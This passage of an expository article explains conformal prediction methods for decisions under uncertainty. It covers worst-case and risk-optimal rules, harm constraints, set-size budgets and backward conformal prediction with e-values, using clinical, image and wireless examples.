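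The rule gives each patient a ceiling on the loss. For the mole and melanoma, the ceiling is 3. The actual loss can exceed the ceiling only if the set omits the true condition, so with 95% coverage this happens for at most 5% of patients. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better worst case for a decision-maker who knows only the sets and their coverage and wants the ceilings to be as low as possible on average. They also prove that a decision-maker with this goal who knows every probability exactly can do just as well using only a prediction set designed for the decision.

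Such sets aren't usually the smallest ones. For a given action and ceiling, the best set includes every label for which the action's loss is at or below the ceiling. If the action is routine follow-up and the ceiling is 0, the mole, the keratosis and the dermatofibroma all belong in the set. Leaving one out would make the set smaller and lower its coverage without improving the decision.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays with four possible labels. They compared it with a rule that treats the classifier's corrected probabilities as right and minimises the expected loss. That rule had the best average result but took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. At α = 0.02, the conformal method reduced that share to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%.

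The 60% probably depends a lot on the classifier. Li and Yu later used the same X-ray collection and losses with a newer classifier, and minimising the expected loss left only 4.5% of all abnormal cases without action.

The ceilings hold on average over all patients, so they could fail more often among the patients sent home under the rule. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses this by making the guarantee hold separately for each action.

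### What happens outside the set

The worst-case rule ignores every label outside the set. This is risky if a missed disease can be catastrophic, because a 5% chance of a huge loss can matter more than anything inside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise the expected loss in the worst population that the coverage allows. That population puts a probability of 1 − α on the worst label inside the set and α on the worst label outside it, if the latter is worse. The risk of an action is then

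worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts as zero if it is negative. They call the full method, which also designs the sets, risk-optimal conformal prediction.

They tested it with two loss tables for the chest X-rays. The first is equivalent to the one Kiyani and colleagues used. The second multiplies the losses for the worst mismatches by ten, and its values are in brackets where they differ from the first.

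| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 (100) | 0 | 7 (70) | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 (100) | 7 (70) | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 (90) | 6 (60) | 6 (60) | 0 |

Even when the set contains only one label, the risk-optimal rule can choose more tests, depending on the losses and on α. Suppose the set contains only "normal" and α is 0.1. The worst-case rule chooses no action, which has a loss of 0 if the patient is normal. The risk-optimal rule also counts the possible loss if the true label is outside the set. With the first table, no action has a risk of 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 6 for more tests, so this rule also chooses no action. With the second table, the risk of no action rises to 10, and the rule chooses more tests. If α were 0.05, that risk would be 5, and the rule would choose no action.

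With the first table, the risk-optimal method made fewer critical mistakes than the method of Kiyani and colleagues, but its average loss was slightly higher. With the second table, the worst-case method's losses rose sharply as α grew. The risk-optimal method's losses stayed stable and it made almost no critical mistakes, but its average loss was no better than the loss from simply minimising the expected loss with corrected probabilities.

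The formula also treats α as the chance that this particular patient's set is wrong, which marginal coverage doesn't ensure. If singletons are wrong 14% of the time, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the formula with α = 0.1 understates the risk of acting on them. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that their derivation assumes stronger coverage than they can guarantee, and they rely on experiments to show that the rule works anyway.

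### Limiting serious errors directly

Average loss can be low even when there are serious errors on a rare disease, so Li and Yu measure these errors separately. They define a serious error as taking no action on an abnormal case for the X-rays, and as giving routine follow-up to someone with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma for the skin images.

Their harm-constrained method chooses each set by minimising

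(risk of the set's best action) − β × (probability of the labels in the set) + γ × (probability of a severe condition).

The last term applies only if the set leads to a harmful action. A larger β favours higher coverage, a larger γ favours safer actions, and γ = 0 gives the risk-optimal method. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the calibration data. The three methods that use sets have a coverage target of 95%.

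| Method | X-rays: set size, of 4 | X-rays: loss | X-rays: serious errors | Skin: set size, of 8 | Skin: loss | Skin: serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic score | 1.01 | 0.39 | 4.86% | 4.79 | 1.91 | 0.57% |
| Risk-optimal | 1.02 | 0.39 | 4.68% | 5.74 | 1.48 | 1.84% |
| Harm-constrained | 1.73 | 1.18 | 0.54% | 6.17 | 1.53 | 0.66% |
| Lowest expected loss, no sets | – | 0.39 | 4.46% | – | 1.14 | 3.22% |
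| Always a safe action, no sets | – | 2.94 | 0% | – | 1.25 | 0% |

On the X-rays, the harm-constrained method prevented nearly nine in ten of the serious errors that the risk-optimal method made. The average loss tripled, mostly because more healthy people got tests they didn't need, but it was still much lower than the loss from always taking a safe action. Whether this is a good trade depends on how trustworthy the loss table is. When Li and Yu halved the losses for serious errors and repeated the procedure, the error rate rose to about 3%.

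The skin results count against prediction sets, because always taking a safe action led to no serious errors and a lower loss than any of the methods with sets. The same baseline had a lower loss than the harm-constrained method in a third test, on eye scans, where neither made a serious error. The risk-optimal row comes from Li and Yu's own version of that method. Wang and Dobriban's software made fewer serious errors on the skin images (0.47%) than the harm-constrained method, although its coverage was slightly lower.

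Set size can be misleading, as the skin images show. The risk-optimal sets had about one more label than those from the basic score, yet the average loss was 22% lower. They also led to more serious errors, so a clinic needs to know more than the set size and average loss.

Li and Yu also test whether the data support a claim such as "at most 1% of severe cases get a harmful action". If the calibration data contain no serious errors at all, the number of severe cases needed to support a limit of δ is at least

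log(η) / log(1 − δ),

where η is the error probability allowed for each test. For the X-rays, they compared 2,394 versions of the method, so η had to be tiny, and a 1% limit would have required 1,233 severe cases without an error. They had 366. Fixing one version in advance would have reduced the requirement to 459. They could support a limit of 5% for the X-rays and the skin images overall, but not for squamous cell carcinoma. There were no errors among its 42 cases, but after the correction for multiple tests this only shows that the error rate is below about 22%.

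None of this accounts for limited capacity. When Li and Yu added the option of referring a patient to a specialist, the average loss on the X-rays fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the penalty they assigned to a referral. At the lowest penalty, the method referred every patient. Referral may be the right decision for each patient separately, but a hospital can't refer everyone if its specialists can see only twenty patients a day.

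### When counting labels is good enough

Set size is a reasonable proxy for the time or money a set will require when each label needs a separate check and the checks take about the same amount. This is true of the clinic with 300 tests and of a person who looks through a list of possible matches one by one. Methods that limit the false positives (wrong labels) in a set also suit cases where each wrong label wastes about the same amount of work.

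If the checks have different prices, the clinic can add up their prices instead of counting labels. A set of three diagnoses that each need a £20 blood test costs £60 to check, while a set with one diagnosis that needs a £300 biopsy costs five times as much. If one test can distinguish several labels, as a genetic test can, the clinic should count its price once.

When several labels lead to the same action, the cost can rise while the total number of labels falls. Suppose that of 120 skin patients, 80 get the set {mole, keratosis, dermatofibroma} and 40 get the set {mole, melanoma}. The sets contain 320 labels in total, and the clinic needs 40 biopsies under the worst-case rule. If instead 40 patients get the first set and 80 get the second, the total falls to 280 labels, but the clinic needs 80 biopsies.

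## Fixing the size first and letting coverage vary

A clinic that can afford three follow-up tests per patient can list the classifier's three highest-ranked diagnoses and measure how often the list contains the right one. This frequency is the coverage, and once the clinic has fixed the list size, it depends on the classifier and the patients.

### Counting hits

Suppose the clinic tries its top-three sets on 1,000 patients with known diagnoses, none of whom it used to train the classifier, and 940 of the sets contain the true diagnosis. The clinic may have been lucky with these patients, so its coverage for future patients could be below 94%. Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of luck. If the n patients are independent draws from one population, the probability that the observed share exceeds the true coverage by t or more is at most

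exp(−2nt²).

For n = 1,000, this equals 5% when t is √(log(20)/2,000), or about 0.039. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that its coverage is at least 90.1%. (An exact calculation with the binomial distribution raises this lower limit to about 92.6%.)

The clinic may want to compare several sizes before choosing one. It can do so without the correction usually needed when picking a favourable result from several. The coverage of a top-k set is the probability that the true label's rank is k or better, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margin of 3.9 percentage points for all ranks at once. The clinic's results might look like this.

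| Diagnoses listed | Hits among 1,000 patients | Lower limit on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 742 | 70.3% |
| 2 | 871 | 83.2% |
| 3 | 940 | 90.1% |
| 4 | 968 | 92.9% |

All four limits hold together with 95% confidence, so the clinic can choose three diagnoses after looking at the table.

Unlike the conformal guarantee, which averages over calibration sets, this one applies to the specific lists the clinic will use. It is still an average over patients, and the clinic has to accept whatever coverage it finds. At clinic 2 in the earlier example, that would be at most about 56% for lists of two diagnoses. Patients with an obvious diagnosis also get lists as long as everyone else's, which may have hindered the people who got three fixed suggestions in the 2024 experiment.

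### A budget for the average set

If a clinic's patients all share the same pool of tests, the average set size may matter more than the size of each set. The clinic can then use one threshold for everybody, as in conformal prediction, but choose it to limit the average set size. Suppose there are six possible diagnoses and the clinic wants an average of at most two per patient. It takes 999 past records and picks the highest threshold at which the prediction sets for those records contain no more than 1,994 diagnoses in total. The next patient's set can add at most six, so the 1,000 sets together contain at most 2,000.

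The next patient's set therefore has an expected size of at most two. If the clinic could include that patient's record when it picked the threshold, and limited the total size of all 1,000 sets to 2,000, the threshold would treat the 1,000 patients alike. By exchangeability, each patient's set would then have an expected size of at most two. The clinic's actual threshold is never higher than this hypothetical one, so the next patient's actual set is never larger.

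The past records need confirmed diagnoses only for the next step, which is to estimate how often the sets contain the correct diagnosis. In *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same calibration data for both steps. They pick the highest threshold that keeps the average size of the prediction sets on the calibration data within the budget. They then compute a lower limit on coverage that holds for every threshold at once, so it is valid for the one they picked.

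In one of their tests, a base station had to decide which of eight beam directions to try for each user, with a budget of one, two or three directions on average. The mean set size matched the budget when averaged over repeated calibrations. Individual calibrations deviated from it, but by less when they used more data. The researchers had allowed the reported error rate to be too low in 10% of the repetitions, and it was too low in fewer than that.

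Another kind of budget limits the wrong labels, or false positives. When each case has exactly one true label, this is nearly the same as limiting the size, because

mean number of wrong labels = mean set size − coverage.

For example, the variable sets at clinic 1 averaged 2.4 diagnoses with 91.3% coverage, so they contained about 1.5 wrong diagnoses per patient. The distinction between a set's size and its number of wrong labels matters more when a case can have several true labels or none, as in a search for molecules that act on a particular protein. Adam Fisch and colleagues developed a method for such problems in 2022. The user limits either the average number of false positives or the probability that they exceed a certain number, and the method tries to include as many true labels as it can. A laboratory that can afford to test only a few inactive molecules knows roughly what testing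 the list will cost, but not how many active molecules it will miss.

### Why one can't just raise α

If a clinic changes α after seeing a prediction set, the standard conformal guarantee no longer holds. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks for 99% coverage and gets seven diagnoses. At 98% the set would have only three, and most doctors would prefer that. Gauthier and colleagues compare changing α at that point to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives the desired result.

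We can calculate how bad this can get. A label's p-value is the share of the n+1 scores that are at least as large as its own. In the standard method, the set at level α contains every label whose p-value is above α. With n = 99 and no ties, the true label's p-value, P, is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.

Let α̃ be a level the user chooses after seeing the data. The set misses the true label when P ≤ α̃. To compare errors with the stated level, we can use a ratio that equals 1/α̃ when the set misses and 0 when it doesn't. For a level α fixed in advance, the expected ratio is the error rate divided by α, which the usual guarantee keeps at or below 1.

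For a level chosen afterwards, a miss means that α̃ is at least P, so the ratio can't be more than 1/P. The worst possible choice is α̃ = P every time, which makes the ratio exactly 1/P. Its expected value is then

(1/100) × (100/1 + 100/2 + … + 100/100) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19.

This is the harmonic number of 100. More calibration data makes the worst case worse, since with 999 cases the sum is about 7.49.

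A doctor cannot deliberately set α̃ to P, because that would require knowing the true diagnosis. But a size limit can have much the same effect. Suppose a disease is either present or absent, the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and its confidence in the more likely answer is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The clinic raises α until only one answer is left in the set.

When the classifier is 90% confident for a patient, the other answer has a score of 0.90. Only a fifth of patients have a classifier confidence of 90% or more, and the less likely answer is true for 5% of them, so only 1% of true labels have a score that high. With a large calibration set, the clinic would report a level of about 1% for a set that is wrong 10% of the time. Over all patients, the sets are wrong 25% of the time and the average reported level is 8.3%. With 99 calibration cases, the expected ratio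 is about 3.8, which isn't far from the worst case.

E-values, which the 1998 method used, avoid this problem because they are never negative and have a mean of at most 1 when the assumption under test holds. Here the assumption is that a given label is the true one, and the set at level α leaves out the labels with e-values of 1/α or more. Let E be the true label's e-value. If the set at level α̃ misses the true label, the ratio is 1/α̃, which is at most E. If the set includes the true label, the ratio is 0, which is also at most E. The expected ratio is therefore at most the expected value of E, which is at most 1, however the user chose α̃.

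Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, use a theorem by Nick Koning, which states that a p-value P allows choosing the error level after seeing the data only if the expected value of 1/P is at most 1, so 1/P must be an e-value. With n = 99 calibration examples, rank-based p-values would meet this condition if they were all multiplied by 5.19, but a label with a p-value of 0.05 would then be treated as if its p-value were 0.26.

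### Backward conformal prediction

Gauthier and colleagues built backward conformal prediction on this property. The user starts with a size rule, which takes the calibration data and the new patient's record and returns T, the largest number of labels allowed. The rule can set the same limit for everyone, such as two, or allow more labels for unusual records.

The method then gives each label y an e-value, which is the label's score s(y) divided by the average of all n+1 scores:

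e(y) = s(y) / [(S₁ + … + Sₙ + s(y)) / (n+1)].

The scores must be positive. To check that this ratio is an e-value, suppose y is the true label and compute the same ratio for each of the n+1 cases. Each ratio is a score divided by the average score, so they add up to n+1. By exchangeability, they all have the same expected value, which must be 1.

Next, the method finds

α̃ = the smallest α for which at most T labels have an e-value below 1/α.

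Raising α lowers the cut-off 1/α, so the labels drop out one by one, starting with the worst fit. The method stops as soon as T labels are left. The level α̃ is then 1 divided by the e-value of the last label to drop out. If that label's score is s, the formula becomes, as Su and colleagues write it,

α̃ = (S₁ + … + Sₙ + s) / ((n+1)s).

Suppose n = 99, the calibration scores add up to 30, and the classifier gives a new patient's four possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability.

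| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | e-value | Cap that makes this the last to drop out | α̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.67 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.42 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 7.13 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 9.08 | 3 | 0.11 |

For diagnosis 2, the average score is (30 + 1.39)/100 = 0.314, and 1.39/0.314 is about 4.42. A doctor who wants one diagnosis therefore gets {1} at α = 0.23, and a doctor who can check two gets {1, 2} at α = 0.14. If the doctor instead fixed α at 0.10, the cut-off would be 10 and the set would contain all four diagnoses.

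The e-values guarantee that the ratio of error to level is at most 1 on average over patients and calibration sets, but the level doesn't limit the error probability for this patient. If the classifier's probabilities are right, the set {1} has a level of 23% but is wrong for 40% of patients like this one. The set of three diagnoses has a level of 11% and is wrong for 5% of them.

Low levels are also hard to reach. In this example the formula simplifies to α̃ = 0.01 + 0.30/s, so a level of 5% requires a score of 7.5. For that score, the most likely diagnosis left off the list would need a probability of no more than about 1 in 1,800.

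### Estimating the coverage

A hospital would rather have one coverage figure than a ratio or a different level for each patient. The main guarantee in backward conformal prediction is that coverage is approximately at least 1 − E[α̃], where E[α̃] is the average miscoverage level, but the hospital doesn't know E[α̃].

The earlier paper on e-values had already produced sets of a fixed maximum size, using images of 62 kinds of handwritten characters. For one image, a cap of five characters gave a level of 0.07. But to turn such levels into a coverage figure, it needed an extra assumption about how much α̃ varies. Backward conformal prediction replaces that assumption with a leave-one-out estimate:

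1. Take one calibration case and treat it as the new case.
2. Use the other n−1 cases as the calibration set and compute the level for the case left out.
3. Repeat this for every calibration case and average the n levels.

Computing each level requires the scores of all possible labels for the left-out case, but not its true label. With 99 calibration patients, the hospital gets 99 levels, and 1 minus their average is its estimated coverage. If the estimate is too low, the hospital can allow more diagnoses and estimate coverage again.

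Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that was 91.1% accurate. They tried caps of one, two and three labels and calibration sets of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 images. For each combination, they drew a calibration set and one new image 200 times. Actual coverage was above 1 minus the average level in every combination, as guaranteed. The leave-one-out estimate was close to the average level, and closer with more calibration images. With only 100 images, the levels of individual images were often too optimistic.

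With a constant cap, the method's sets are the top-k sets. A cap of one gives the classifier's top answer, so coverage on these photographs equals the classifier's accuracy, which we already know is about 91%. The experiment therefore tests only how well the method estimates coverage.

The same applies to a second test, which classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. Standard conformal prediction with α = 0.02 gave 33 of 200 patients both labels and one patient an empty set. Backward conformal prediction with a cap of one label gave no patient both labels. But the classifier was 97.7% accurate, and reporting its top answer with that figure would also have given every patient a single label.

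### When the stated coverage is wrong

The main guarantee is approximate because it replaces an average of ratios with a ratio of averages. The e-values guarantee that error/α̃ is at most 1 on average. Gauthier and colleagues use a first-order Taylor approximation to conclude that the average error is at most the average α̃, and they say this is reasonable when α̃ stays close to its mean. But α̃ depends on the patient, so it can vary a lot.

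Populations in which the approximation fails are easy to find. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. For 80% of patients, the less likely diagnosis has a probability of one in a million. For the other 20%, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. The clinic caps each prediction set at one diagnosis and has a large calibration set.

The average score of the true diagnosis is about 0.139, and nearly all of it comes from the unclear patients. A clear patient's second diagnosis has a score of 13.8, so the level is 0.139/13.8, or about 0.01. For an unclear patient it is 0.139/0.713, or about 0.19. The average level is

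0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.047,

so the clinic would report coverage of about 95%. In fact, the sets are wrong for 0.2 × 0.49 = 9.8% of patients, more than twice the stated rate. The ratio guarantee holds comfortably, with an expected ratio of about 0.5. The clinic goes wrong only when it turns the ratio into a coverage figure.

Many real populations mix clear and unclear cases, so this is a serious weakness. It didn't show up on CIFAR-10, where the levels were conservative. One plausible reason is that neural networks often assign high probability to wrong labels. Each such error adds a very large score to the calibration sum, which raises α̃ for every case.

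An appendix to the paper gives a variant that doesn't need the approximation. A set misses the true label exactly when α̃E is at least 1, so the probability of a miss is at most the expected value of α̃E. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

P(miss) ≤ √E[α̃²] × √E[E²].

We can estimate the first factor by leaving out one case at a time, as before, but squaring the levels before averaging them. With a large calibration set, the second factor is close to √E[S²]/E[S], where S is the true label's score. This ratio is never below 1 and grows when a few scores are much larger than the rest. In the population above, the two factors are about 0.087 and 2.24, so the bound is 19.5%, which is correct but twice the true error rate.

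### When it is too cautious

Backward conformal prediction can also greatly overstate the error rate. In the earlier population, where confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the top answer is wrong 25% of the time, but the method's average level is about 38% with the logarithmic score and a large calibration set.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this caution to Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity with a mean of 1 exceeds 1/α with probability at most α. The inequality is exact only if the quantity is always either 0 or 1/α. Scores usually take many values in between, which makes the bound loose.

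Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation*, reshape the scores to fit the inequality better. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best transformation sets a score to 0 if the label would fit within the size limit and to a positive number if it wouldn't. The optimal positive number depends on unknown probabilities, so they approximate it. The transformation changes the stated coverage but not the sets.

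On three image collections, the average gap between estimated and actual coverage fell from 4.20 to 1.12 percentage points. For CIFAR-10 with sets capped at two labels, it fell from 5.38 to 0.72. A smaller gap could matter to a hospital that automates a diagnosis only when the estimated coverage is high enough, because underestimating coverage sends doctors cases that could safely be automated.

However, lowering the levels helps only if they were too high. Su and colleagues use a simple version of the transformation, in which the positive number is the score of the best label left out. In the population of clear and unclear patients, this version would lower the average level from 4.7% to about 2.4%, even further from the true error rate of 9.8%. In their beam tests, the original method met the 10% failure limit, but the transformed method, which was not designed to meet it, understated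 the error rate too often.

Their version also shows what the transformation does. If the best label left out has the same score in every case, the level becomes

(number of calibration cases whose set misses the true label + 1) / (n+1),

which is almost the same as counting misses directly.

### When a count is enough

Gauthier and colleagues point out that, when the cap is constant and the cases are independent and come from one population, the user can estimate coverage by counting how often the top-T set contains the true label. This requires neither e-values nor a Taylor approximation. In the population of clear and unclear patients, about 902 of 1,000 top answers would be right, and the clinic could report with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 86.3%.

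The count also needs far less data for a guarantee. The paper on backward conformal prediction gives a formula for how far its leave-one-out estimate can be from the true average level. If the largest possible score is ten times the smallest, the formula requires about 64 million calibration cases for a margin of five percentage points with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a direct count with 600 cases. In the experiments, the leave-one-out estimate was much more accurate than the formula guarantees, but a hospital couldn't use the formula to prove that accuracy.

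The theorem behind the formula also assumes that at least one label in every case has an e-value below 1. Gauthier and colleagues consider this a mild condition, but it fails for the patient in the worked example, whose lowest e-value is 1.67. With an average score of 0.30, meeting the condition would require the top diagnosis to have a probability above about 0.74 for every patient.

E-values are more useful when the size rule depends on the calibration data. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues based the cap on the labels of the 20 calibration images most similar to each new one. The rule allowed up to three labels if these images had many different labels, and only one if they mostly agreed. Because the calibration labels help determine the caps, counting hits on the same data could overestimate coverage. Coverage was again above 1 minus the average level. A user with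 plenty of data could still avoid e-values by using half of the cases to build the rule and the other half to count the hits.

### Learning which level to use

Instead of capping every set, *Adaptive Coverage Policies* aims for an average size. A small neural network chooses a level for each case, and the training process minimises

set size + λ × α̃,

averaged over the calibration cases, with each one left out in turn. Without the second term, the network could make every set empty by choosing a very high level. A larger λ leads to lower levels and larger sets, so the user can adjust λ until the average size is right. On CIFAR-10 with a target of two labels, the search ended with an average of 2.00 on the calibration images and 2.07 on 100 new ones.

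The researchers used 100 calibration images and λ = 50 to compare three ways of building sets with the same average level. They averaged the figures over five calibration sets.

| Method | Average set size |
|---|---|
| E-values, level chosen for each image | 1.63 |
| E-values, same level for all images | 1.92 |
| Standard conformal prediction, same level for all images | 1.18 |

Choosing the level for each image removed some of the extra size that e-values add, but the standard sets were still much smaller. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a user with a record of past predictions can work out a suitable level beforehand and use the standard method, which may be preferable. A hospital could do this with last year's records.

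### Budgets for concepts, prices and wireless links

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies size budgets to classifiers that first recognise concepts in the input and then derive the label from them by a fixed rule. For example, such a classifier might recognise two handwritten digits and add them. The method, called COCOCO, builds one prediction set for the concepts and another for the label, then removes anything the rule contradicts.

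Suppose the possible digit pairs are (3, 6) and (5, 6), and the set of possible sums is {9, 10}. Neither pair adds up to 10, so 10 drops out. The pair (5, 6) also drops out because its sum, 11, isn't in the set. If the rule is correct and both original sets contain the truth, this step never removes it, so it can shrink the sets without adding errors. Bortolotti and colleagues use e-values so that the user can also limit the set size and get the highest coverage within that limit.

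Su and colleagues limit the set by a budget instead of a number of labels, and labels can use different amounts of it. In one test, a Wi-Fi receiver had to detect which of four frequency bands contained interference. Protecting two of the bands used 1 unit of the budget each, and protecting the other two used half a unit each. The receiver added bands, most probable first, until the next one would have exceeded the budget. A clinic could do the same, counting the price of each follow-up test against its budget.

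They also used the ratio guarantee directly instead of converting it into a coverage figure, so they didn't need the Taylor approximation. Across three wireless tasks, the average ratio of error to stated level stayed at or below 1 for both the original and the transformed method. They compared this with a simpler estimate, the sum of the classifier's probabilities for the labels outside the set, which often gave ratios above 1 and so understated the risk.

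The difference was largest in a task where a base station estimated a user's distance to aim its beam. Error probabilities estimated from the model's own probabilities were close to zero for many of the sets that missed the user's true position. The e-value methods never gave such low estimates for those misses, and their estimates were also clearly more accurate. On the task with eight beam directions, however, the original e-value method was the least accurate of the methods tested because its estimates were too high.
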